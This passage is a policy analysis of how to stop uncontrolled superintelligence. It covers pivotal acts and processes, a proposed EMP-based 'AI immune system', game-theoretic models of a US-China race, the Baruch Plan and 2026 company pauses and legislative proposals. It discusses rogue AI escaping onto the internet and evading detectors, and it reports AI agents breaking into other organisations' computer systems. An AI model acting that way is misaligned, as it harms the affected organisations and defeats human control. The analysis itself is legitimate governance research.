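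## Prevention by many actors: pivotal processes

One actor strong enough to stop every AI project would be dangerous, so some people who want the same result would prefer that many institutions achieve it together. The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued for this in two 2022 posts. He agrees with Yudkowsky that an AI able to stop every other project can't be safe merely because it is weak, but he concludes that no actor should try to stop the others on its own.

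### The harm done by planning a pivotal act

Critch's first post is about an AI company that plans to shut down every other project by force once it has AGI. The company might wipe rivals' data, send tiny robots to destroy their chips, run media campaigns against them, or threaten to do these things. Critch argues that such a plan does harm long before anyone carries it out.

The company has to hire people who are willing to break property law and cross national borders. They will tend to distrust other organisations and, as the company grows, each other. The chief executive has to wonder whether an employee will walk out with the AI on a thumb drive for some greater good. Once the company has a powerful system, the staff will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can interfere.

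Rivals will probably hear of the plan, because staff move between companies. They will then fear for their data centres, and perhaps for their lives if an attack on hardware goes wrong. That gives each of them a reason to take more risks to reach AGI first. MIRI's 2017 strategy needed a long lead over competitors, and if Critch is right, the strategy would shorten that lead.

This is a prediction about human behaviour, and Critch offers no cases to support it. He says none of the successful AI companies seemed to have such a plan, so there was nothing to observe. The prediction is still plausible, since supporters of MAIM expect states to react to a bid for dominance in much the same way.

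He also thinks the usual argument for the plan has a gap. He agrees that someone has to stop the other projects, but he doesn't think the first group to build safe AGI has to do it alone and by force. He argues that a company will develop surprising abilities on its way to AGI, and that it can demonstrate these to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate everyone.

That reply depends on outsiders reacting well. Paul Christiano, who is also sceptical of pivotal acts, grants in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that there may be no strong consensus about the danger until AI already poses a serious risk each year. He thinks there is a good chance the world would respond in a totally unproductive way even with a consensus.

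Critch wants humanity to have ways of destroying computer hardware quickly in an emergency, for example when an AI has escaped onto the internet. He doesn't object to force as such, but he doesn't want AI companies to plan or build these methods.

### The "AI immune system"

The second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, distinguishes a pivotal outcome, a change large enough to move humanity onto a safer path, from the way people reach it. They can reach it through a pivotal act, in which one institution imposes the change, or a pivotal process, in which many institutions each make part of it.

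Critch's example is an "AI immune system" with two parts. The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure. A network of non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse emitters then shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. Some companies or states might design and build the emitters, while others install them in their own territory.

He argues that this is safer than a single act because the world changes piece by piece. He also thinks it should be easier, because nobody has to staff a company with would-be saboteurs or alarm everyone else by planning to change the world alone. He admits that the coordination problems are very hard and doesn't predict success.

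Critch asks readers to assume that the immune system would be enough, so he can discuss how people could build it. That is a large assumption for the prevention target. The emitters attack machines that are already running rogue agents, so they meet the timing condition only if they fire before an agent can defend itself or copy itself out of range. They wouldn't stop a company from secretly training a dangerous model unless their builders also aimed them at forbidden training.

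### Who runs the emitters?

In reply, Yudkowsky asked how anyone would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to a country that refused. He assumed that whoever ran the emitters would effectively be a global dictatorship. A system can still be coercive even if many institutions share the work of building it.

This is a good objection to the example but a weaker one to processes in general. If each government controlled the emitters on its own soil, the system wouldn't need a world dictatorship, but it would have a gap wherever a government refused to install them or switched them off. If twenty governments each had an independent 95% chance of taking part, there would be only a 36% chance that all of them did. Partial coverage would still help, because most AI chips are in a few countries, but a violator could move to one of the gaps.

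Other readers of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* doubted the technology. One thought that a non-nuclear pulse weapon would still need an explosive charge, so a false alarm could mean firing something like a missile, possibly into Russia or China. Even a detector that wrongly flagged only one computer in a million would raise 1,000 false alarms a day if it checked a billion computers daily.

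Another reader saw four ways to build the detector, each with its own flaw:

- An imprecise detector that fires readily shuts down nearly every computer.
- An imprecise detector that rarely fires lets rogue AI through.
- A precise detector that never changes has to work against future AI that its designers couldn't test it on.
- A precise detector with regular updates gives a rogue AI more to attack, including the people who write the updates.

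A commenter who had worked on hardware and software systems thought careful design could deal with much of this. Machines that inspect internet traffic would send encrypted alerts in a fixed format to an isolated supervisor, and a person would review each alert before anything fired. But the commenter wasn't convinced that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes any recognisable behaviour, which is a problem better engineering doesn't solve.

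### Small contributions

Christiano goes further than Critch and claims that no single act needs to be pivotal. He expects that well before AI becomes catastrophically dangerous, it will speed up alignment research by proposing ideas and finding problems with them. Many modest gains could then add up to a large reduction in risk.

*“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* defends the strict definition of a pivotal act, under which such gains don't count. That definition makes sense for someone choosing a single project, but if it were applied to a process, no step would count, even if the whole process saved everyone.

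A critic in the discussion of Critch's second post gives the example of a programme with an 80% chance of getting 20% of AI developers a year to take safety seriously. If it worked and won over a fifth of the remaining developers each year, it would reach about two-thirds of all developers in five years. That would be a huge improvement, but the other third could still build an uncontrolled superintelligence.

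Carlsmith's advice against planning around the worst case is also a reason to pursue small improvements, most of which people will miss if they look only for decisive acts. The prevention target is harder to meet this way, because it depends on the most reckless capable actor, and a process can improve the average developer's behaviour without changing that actor's.

### When extra steps slow the careful project

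Rob Bensinger of MIRI welcomes pivotal processes as an option but expects that humanity will need something more like a pivotal act. He thinks that if humanity is saved, there is about a 2–5% chance that a pivotal process will be what saves it. The critic with the 20% example gives about the same odds to acts planned as pivotal. Both figures are guesses, by two people who disagree about how suddenly AI will become powerful.

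Bensinger worries most about running out of time. He expects that once one group knows how to build AGI, some AGI will destroy the world within a few years unless an act or process prevents it. He also expects careful projects to be slower than careless ones, so adding any unnecessary step seems suicidal to him.

Suppose a careful company has a twelve-month lead over a careless rival and needs eight months for safety work. If consulting its partners takes another six months, the rival catches up two months before the company finishes. If the process also delays the rival by six months, the company still finishes four months ahead. Bensinger likes non-adversarial ways of slowing the whole field, so his objection applies to a process that delays the careful company more than its rivals.

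He also points out that calling a plan "safer" can mean that it is less likely to *cause* a disaster or that it is less likely to be *followed* by one. Early in the Covid pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration blocked some tests, which reduced the harm that faulty tests could do but left people without tests they needed. A company that renounces pivotal acts is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but whether everyone else is safer depends on what stops the next company from causing one.

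Bensinger also warns that a plan's many layers and actors can hide its flaws. He objects to treating pivotal acts as too villainous to discuss, because people who have refused to think about them will have to improvise if humanity turns out to need one. His objection is compatible with much of Critch's first post, since scholars can analyse pivotal acts without frightening anyone, whereas a company with a large data centre probably can't.

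Another reply is that a pivotal act need not be unilateral. If the major governments jointly dismantled the world's AI chips, that could be a single decisive act by many actors. Critch objects mostly to acting alone, so his objections have little force against governments that agree on such a step. A commenter on his first post proposed comparing unilateral acts with multilateral ones, and guessed that aiming for a unilateral act was many times more likely to succeed, even allowing for how rivals would react. Critch answered that this ignored the harm done merely by intending such an act. Neither offered evidence on the odds.

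Rivals would start reacting to a company's early attitude before the AGI existed, without knowing whether it would be aligned. That attitude therefore matters even if, as some argue, an aligned AGI would later talk the company out of a bad plan or into a good one.

### Karnofsky's deployment problem

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a middle course. *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) discusses the "deployment problem" of what to do when you are close to building extremely powerful AI that might be dangerous. It compares the problem to a race through a minefield in which one mine can kill all the runners. Rushing might cause the catastrophe, but waiting might let someone less careful build the AI first. In *Success without dignity*, he says people often discuss the problem in terms of pivotal acts, which isn't the framing he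 prefers.

He hopes that careful actors will together have enough power to "contain" careless ones, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned AI or by stopping that AI from causing a catastrophe. He sees six kinds of work that would help:

- *Alignment.* Careful developers do much more safety work than they need to sell a product.
- *Threat assessment.* They measure how dangerous their systems are and demonstrate the danger to others.
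- *Avoiding races.* Companies make deals or merge, so that none has to hurry.
- *Selective sharing.* They publish safety methods but protect model weights and restrict information that would help careless developers.
- *Monitoring.* Companies first promise not to deploy systems that fail agreed tests. New companies feel pressure to follow, and governments later write similar rules into laws and treaties.
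- *Defensive deployment.* Safe AI fixes security holes and competes for the money and allies that a rogue system would need.

In a more detailed version, Karnofsky imagines a company called Magma, which has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy comparable AI. Magma works with an international agency that tracks AI projects and tries to stop dangerous ones. In the first phase, Magma tries to make a powerful system safe. In the second, the company and the agency use safe systems to reduce the danger from other developers. The third begins when the risk of anyone deploying misaligned AI is very low.

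If these measures fail, the plan can end in something very close to a pivotal act. The agency might ask governments to suppress AI development by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and threats of military action. As a last resort, Karnofsky would even consider deploying a system with a real chance of causing catastrophe if the alternative was to stand by while others deployed theirs.

It also keeps part of the circularity problem, because the second phase needs a powerful AI that its owner can trust. The first phase doesn't need one, and other developers can do much of its work too.

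Containment is a weaker goal than the prevention target, because a careless company may still build a dangerous system if safe systems can hold it off. Karnofsky acknowledges that containment might fail, since a dangerous system might do catastrophic damage even against safe ones with several times its resources. Careful actors would then have to stop nearly every dangerous deployment, and would face most of the difficulties of the prevention target.

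*Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* extends his scenario and gives two people's estimates of the chance that Magma avoids an AI-caused existential catastrophe: 25% and 56%. They expected that doubling the effort on reducing risk would change the relative risk by only 3% and 0.4% respectively. These are personal judgements about an imagined company, but neither comes close to guaranteeing that it would avoid catastrophe.

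### Can a process guarantee prevention?

A process can make a successful attempt unlikely, perhaps very unlikely, but it can't guarantee that no actor is able to build uncontrolled superintelligence. Neither can acts or treaties, but a process has the added weakness that there may be nobody responsible for finding and closing its gaps.

Suppose a violator has to get past four independent safeguards: chip sellers who check their buyers, data centres that check their customers, employees who report wrongdoing, and a government that shuts down illegal projects. If each misses a third of attempts, about 1.2% get past all four. With ten attempts over a decade, the chance that none succeeds would be 88%, close to the 90% standard used earlier.

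But a government running a secret project can order its own chip sellers and data centres to ignore it. Without those two safeguards, about 11% of attempts succeed, and the chance that ten such attempts all fail drops to 31%. A process therefore works best against companies and small groups. Against a great power, it needs safeguards that the power can't switch off, and those are hard to create without a treaty or a dominant actor.

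The choice between these routes is partly a choice between relying on technical ability and relying on political ability, as another commenter on Critch's first post suggested. A group could do without allies if it had a perfectly obedient superintelligence, or without AI if every government obeyed it.

| | Pivotal act | Pivotal process | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Usually one company, government or AI system | Many companies and governments, each doing part of the work | Member governments and an agency they create |
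| AI capability needed | Usually very high | None for regulation, but potentially very high for defensive deployment | Little or none, though AI could help with inspections |
| Legitimacy | Low if one actor imposes it, higher if governments agree first | Fairly high if each actor stays within its own authority | High among members, disputed by states that refuse to join |
| Speed | Fast once the AI exists, which may be too late | Uneven; some parts can start immediately | Slow to negotiate, then months to find and register chips |
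| Main failure | The actor loses control of its AI or abuses its power | A reckless actor slips through a gap, or the careful slow down more than the careless | A great power refuses to join, cheats or leaves |

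## Whether the great powers have reason to agree

A treaty can meet the prevention target only if the United States and China both join, and neither will join unless it expects to be better off. Many critics think neither can expect this, because a country that pauses will lose to one that keeps going.

### The racing objection

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from AI, called for a ban on superintelligence until the public strongly supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that this would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pethokoukis pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than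 $53 billion of investment.

Daniel Castro, who heads the technology think tank ITIF, made a similar case in September 2026 against a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence. In ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026), he argues that China would not stop developing superintelligence even if the United States did, and that a ban would therefore give China a strategic advantage without removing the danger.

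The strongest form of the objection grants that superintelligence could kill everyone and holds that even a government that fears this should race. If one country pauses and its rival doesn't, the rival may still lose control of its system, and if the rival keeps control, the country that paused has lost anyway. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash, who adds that the loser can't retaliate by building its own superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety.

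Aschenbrenner's part of the argument holds only if the leader cares about safety and its rival does not attack first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt both conditions. The rest of the argument is a good reason not to pause alone. Under a treaty, each country pauses only if the other does, so this reasoning counts against a treaty only if the rival would refuse, cheat or leave.

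### A two-state game

A small game shows when a government would want to cheat. Its numbers are purely illustrative. Winning the race safely is worth 10, losing it is worth −10, a mutual pause is worth 2 to each state, and a catastrophe is worth −100 to both. Let *p* be the chance that racing ends in catastrophe. A state that races alone always wins if there is no catastrophe, and if both race, each wins half the time. One state's expected payoffs are then:

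| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 2 | −10 − 90*p* |
| **Race** | 10 − 110*p* | −100*p* |

If the rival pauses, racing is better only when

10 − 110*p* > 2,

which means *p* must be below 8/110, or about 7%. Below that level the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. Here the racing objection is right, unless a treaty changes the payoffs.

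Above 7%, a state that expects its rival to pause does better by pausing too. But if it expects the rival to race, it should still race, because joining in gives it an even chance of winning and adds nothing to the danger. Mutual pause and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and trust decides between them. A state should pause if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is more than

(10 − 10*p*) / (2 + 100*p*).

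| Chance of catastrophe | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Trust needed to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | −5 | −14.5 | No amount is enough |
| 10% | −1 | −10 | −19 | 75% |
| 20% | −12 | −20 | −28 | 36% |
| 50% | −45 | −50 | −55 | 10% |

The game assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If competition makes both careless, that assumption understates the danger of racing. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% with one racer and 20% with two. If the rival races, joining then yields −20 and staying out yields −19, so pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does. But the margin is small, and a government would have to be quite sure that joining would raise the risk that much.

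### When states disagree about the danger

Suppose American leaders put *p* at 20% and Chinese leaders put it at 5%. China then races regardless of what the United States does. The United States, knowing this, races too, because −20 is better than −28. The less worried government, whichever it is, determines whether both race.

The worried government could offer the other something in return for stopping, perhaps trade concessions or shared access to safe AI. In this example, China needs a mutual pause to be worth 4.5 instead of 2. The United States gains 22 by moving from a race to a pause, much more than it would need to give China to make up the difference. Monitoring could also deter cheating. If detection led straight back to a mutual race, a 26% chance of catching China in time would be enough to deter it.

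A government may also value winning more than survival. If winning were worth 100 and catastrophe −100, racing against a pausing rival would be the better choice at any *p* below 49%. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials could revive the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and accept a double-digit risk of losing control. In the game, such officials would count defeat as −100, the same as catastrophe. The 7% threshold stays the same, because a rival that pauses can't win. But at a *p* of 20%, the trust needed rises from 36% to 76%.

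People facing a similar choice have decided the opposite. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses a level of precaution from 0, which makes disaster certain if that team wins, to 1, which makes disaster impossible. Each team's score is its capability minus its precaution level, and the highest score wins. A safe win is worth 1 and a disaster 0. Losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity between the teams.

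When the teams can see one another's capabilities, a team that leads by Δ takes precautions of only Δ/*e*, or 1 if that is smaller. If it were any more careful, the second team would rather overtake it carelessly than let it win. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader's precautions are 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to 60%.

More competing teams and greater enmity between them can both make disaster more likely. So can better information about capabilities, which treaty inspections would provide. Inspections reassure states while the treaty lasts, but if it collapses, each side knows exactly how far it can cut safety to stay in the race.

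Under full enmity, teams in the model consider a disaster exactly as bad as losing, which biases the model toward recklessness. A government that thinks extinction is far worse than defeat has a stronger reason to be careful than any team in the model.

### "The Manhattan Trap"

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions behind racing and argue that they count against it. Those assumptions are that the first superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want to survive. Three dangers follow:

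1. Rivals have reason to attack the project before it finishes, much as under MAIM, because it could defeat their nuclear deterrent.
2. A system able to defeat a great power's army would also be able to defeat its own maker if they lost control of it. A decisive advantage also requires a very fast jump in capability, when control is hardest.
3. The few people who control the system gain the same advantage over their own country, which could end democracy in the state that wins.

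They conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", their name for a game like the one above when *p* exceeds 7%. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is above 11%, so even poor verification could be enough.

The paper's argument against a confident race is strong, but its payoffs assume most of the conclusion. The paper's claim that both states would rather abstain if the dangers are merely "non-negligible" doesn't always follow, as its own example shows. In that example, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they think Chinese dominance is as bad as extinction, they will build. An agreement would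 change their minds only if it reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

RAND researchers have built related models. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) includes what states gain from AI before AGI arrives and their beliefs about when it will arrive. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding cumulative existential risk to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

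### A moratorium out of self-interest

The May 2026 model by Roussel and colleagues calculates how bad a catastrophe has to be before a selfish state will pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe −*C*, where *W* is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1, and *C* can be any size. Racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing carries none. The parameter σ measures uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

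Take two equal states with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1. If both pause, each wins half the time. A state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning to 82%, so it gets

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*)

instead of 0.5. Pausing is better once *C* reaches about 1.6. To pause while the rival races, a state needs *C* to be at least 8.9. Between those values, mutual pause and mutual racing are both stable. On the same scale, catastrophe in the two-state game above comes to 4.5, which falls in that range.

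The model's formulas give these thresholds for other cases:

| Case | *C* needed for a stable mutual pause | *C* needed to pause while the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| More uncertainty, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller prize, *W* = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader wins 88% of even contests | 3.6 | 1.4 for the leader, 16 for the follower |

In the last row, *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1 again. When *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. When *C* is above 3.6, a mutual pause is the only stable outcome, because the leader pauses whatever the follower does.

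That result looks more encouraging for a treaty than it is, because during the model's "pause" both states put safety first and one of them still wins, with a superintelligence it controls. The leader is willing to pause because it will probably win anyway. Most treaties pursuing the prevention target would keep everyone from having superintelligence for many years, so the model doesn't show that a confident leader would sign one.

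It also assumes that both states agree on *C*, choose once, and face no third competitor. The 15% comes from surveys in which 38–51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The paper is a preprint, and two of its co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute. It argues that a pause is becoming more plausible because governments and the public increasingly fear losing control. That trend would raise *C*, but nobody has measured the value either government would put on *C*.

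### American interests

The United States has the best chance of winning the race to superintelligence, so it has the most to lose from a halt. It has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. Its four largest cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, while Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years.

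The two-state game shows roughly how much this matters. If the United States would win 80% of races, a race is worth 6 − 106*p* to it, and it prefers a mutual pause only if *p* exceeds about 4%. An American president who thinks the danger is 2% has no reason to want a treaty, even one that China would obey perfectly.

American policy leans towards racing, but not consistently. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, and in September 2026 President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But his administration has let Nvidia sell advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it isn't single-mindedly racing.

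America would give up less under a narrower ban. Katzke and Futerman point out that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. Mark Beall (2025) similarly told a House committee that he wanted the United States to out-compete China commercially and militarily, but that the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived" and a deal might be possible with proper verification. People with this view would find the MIRI draft much harder to accept, because its limit on training would stop American companies from building models like the ones they already sell.

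### Chinese interests

China's published goals concern leadership in AI generally and its use throughout the economy. A 2017 government plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set adoption targets, including the use of AI agents and smart devices by more than 70% of the population or economy by 2027. Neither document makes superintelligence a national objective.

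Andrew Lohn (2026) told the same congressional commission that China appears to be in a different race. He said American companies want the most capable AI regardless of cost and hope it will improve itself. Brookings adds that Alibaba and DeepSeek do talk about reaching AGI. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China isn't obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". A secret programme would look the same from outside as no programme. They also warn that American talk of a race could persuade China to start one.

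If China isn't trying to build superintelligence, it would give up little by promising not to build it. It would give up much more by accepting limits on chips and research, which could make American superiority permanent. In the two-state game, a follower that expects to lose should welcome any mutual pause, since nobody wins during it, but should be less keen if the pause merely preserves the leader's advantage. Gan shows how sensitive the agreement is to that advantage. If each side keeps its share of control during the pause, the agreement lasts 18.9 months when the leader would get half the control in a race, 10.8 months when it would get 55%, and 2.9 months when it would get 60%.

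China has good reason to ask for equal limits on chips, or for a guaranteed share in whatever follows a pause. The Communist Party also has reason to fear superintelligence, because whoever ran a successful Chinese project could threaten the Party's hold on power, just as whoever ran an American one could threaten Congress.

### Other countries

Most other countries can't win this race, but a catastrophe would kill their citizens too. They should therefore favour an agreement between the two leaders at a much lower *p* than either leader would. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have some leverage because neither great power can quickly replace what they supply to the chip industry, though Taiwan and South Korea also depend on American protection. Taiwan has a particular interest in avoiding an AI race, which would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

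The great powers' interests change as the cost of building dangerous AI falls. A state that could never catch up with the two leaders might overtake them if both stopped. A 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues found 72 projects aiming at AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these projects probably had no prospect of success, but a treaty has to keep working even when that is no longer true.

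Perceived unfairness could also keep countries out. India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. An AI treaty run by Washington and Beijing, with most of the world's AI chips still in American data centres, would invite the same complaint.

### The Baruch Plan

The closest historical test is the American attempt to put atomic energy under international control. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material. Punishment for violators would be certain, and no member of the Security Council could veto it. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

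Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and the veto would stay. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

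Neither side would make the first concession. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own work while America still had the bomb. Gromyko's would have required America to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, so perhaps no wording would have persuaded him. American officials also felt little urgency. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build one.

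This supports the racing objection, because a leader offered to share control of a decisive weapon and the follower preferred to build its own. The MIRI draft avoids one of Baruch's mistakes by letting both great powers keep a veto, though either could then block enforcement. It would still freeze the leader's advantage, because each country would keep the chips it already has.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. America had to give up a weapon it had already used, whereas nobody has a superintelligence to give up. A bomb also stays under its owner's control, so Stalin could reasonably believe that having one would make his country safer. A state that builds a superintelligence it can't control endangers itself even if it wins the race. In the two-state game, Stalin was playing with a low *p*, and AI is different only if leaders believe *p* is high.

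Two other differences make an AI agreement harder. Commercial atomic power did not yet exist in 1946, while AI already brings in large sums and has millions of users who would notice if it were restricted. The leader also has less time to negotiate before others catch up. America had a four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb, but the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by months.

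The United States and the Soviet Union did eventually limit their weapons. In 1972 they agreed to restrict missile defences, because a good enough defence might have let one side attack without fear of retaliation. By then each could destroy the other, and both had long before built the weapons that the Baruch Plan was supposed to prevent. A ban on uncontrolled superintelligence would have to come before either side had one.

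## What governments and AI companies have done so far

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, but not to limit how capable it becomes. American companies had gone further, pausing some of their own training and asking for laws to slow the whole industry. Most of what these governments and companies have done or proposed is pacing, which means developing AI more slowly, or only as fast as safety work allows. A prohibition would instead forbid anyone from building superintelligence until someone with the authority to lift the ban did so.

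### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence is the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. The signatories want the prohibition to last until most scientists agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

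People with very different views have signed the call for a ban on superintelligence. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Meghan, Duchess of Sussex, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and a co-founder of Apple. At least 71,390 people have signed.

Both conditions have to hold, so scientists couldn't lift the ban over the public's objections. The first condition is strict because scientists would have to agree that developers will build superintelligence safely, not just that they could. Surveys suggest that AI researchers are far from agreeing on this.

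The Statement is not binding, and its one sentence does not specify who would impose the prohibition or how to measure consensus. The prohibition also covers controlled superintelligence, which the prevention target permits. In practice the prohibition and the target are fairly close, since the prohibition could end once scientists were confident of control and the public agreed.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

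On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a much more cautious letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison reported 1,324 signatures. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to start the company Safe Superintelligence.

The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz describes the request as preparation for future coordination. He strongly endorses it and would go somewhat further.

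Many methods for verifying a treaty need years of work. If a government paid for that work now, both a slowdown and a ban would be more practical, and even someone who opposes a ban today could want to have that option.

The signatories are also a fairly large share of the people who would have to stop their work under a ban. About a quarter of the companies' technical staff signed if every signatory was technical and the companies hadn't grown since the MIRI draft estimated their staff, but the true share is probably lower.

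They appealed to the government because companies find it hard to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing view among AI developers that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no laboratory could risk going first.

### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic and OpenAI each slowed down on their own for a short period after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models to do safety and security work. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI later cited the competitive disadvantage caused by that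 pause as a reason for common standards.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next model from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports.

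He called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, Anthropic could lose between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over Chinese models through the delay.

The six-week pause would do much less to slow AI development. The testing organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all of that work stopped for six weeks, the company would still make about 1.8 times as much progress over a year as it would have at the old rate. The pause will stop only one stage of training.

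Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence, from one day's trading, that investors will not always punish a company for being careful.

### What the companies want from the law

In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. He proposed independent evaluators with the same access as employees, coordination between companies and governments, and international cooperation. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Critics suspected that tighter rules would protect established companies from new competitors.

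The sequel, which came out with the announcement of the training delay, is more specific about legislation. Under its proposals, companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and authorities could block a release that posed an unacceptable risk. He also wants the law to block training or deployment past certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match.

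Another proposal would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to develop the next one. With a 90-day wait, a company could complete at most about four cycles a year, whereas the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily would allow 26. A wait slows self-improvement but doesn't limit how capable the models eventually become. A company might also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of them "significant" by itself.

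Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he thinks developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But his capability thresholds could become a prohibition in practice if safety never improved enough for the authorities to let anyone past them.

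On the same day, OpenAI came closer to endorsing a prohibition in *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and asked other developers to make the same commitment. They also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and their limits would rise as safeguards improved.

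The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity.

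Unlike a limit on training FLOP, a perplexity limit doesn't become less effective as methods improve, because better methods only bring the developer to it sooner. But later training can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text, so perplexity wouldn't reflect some of the most important gains. Inspectors also need access to a model to test it, and they wouldn't have that access in a secret project.

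### The White House

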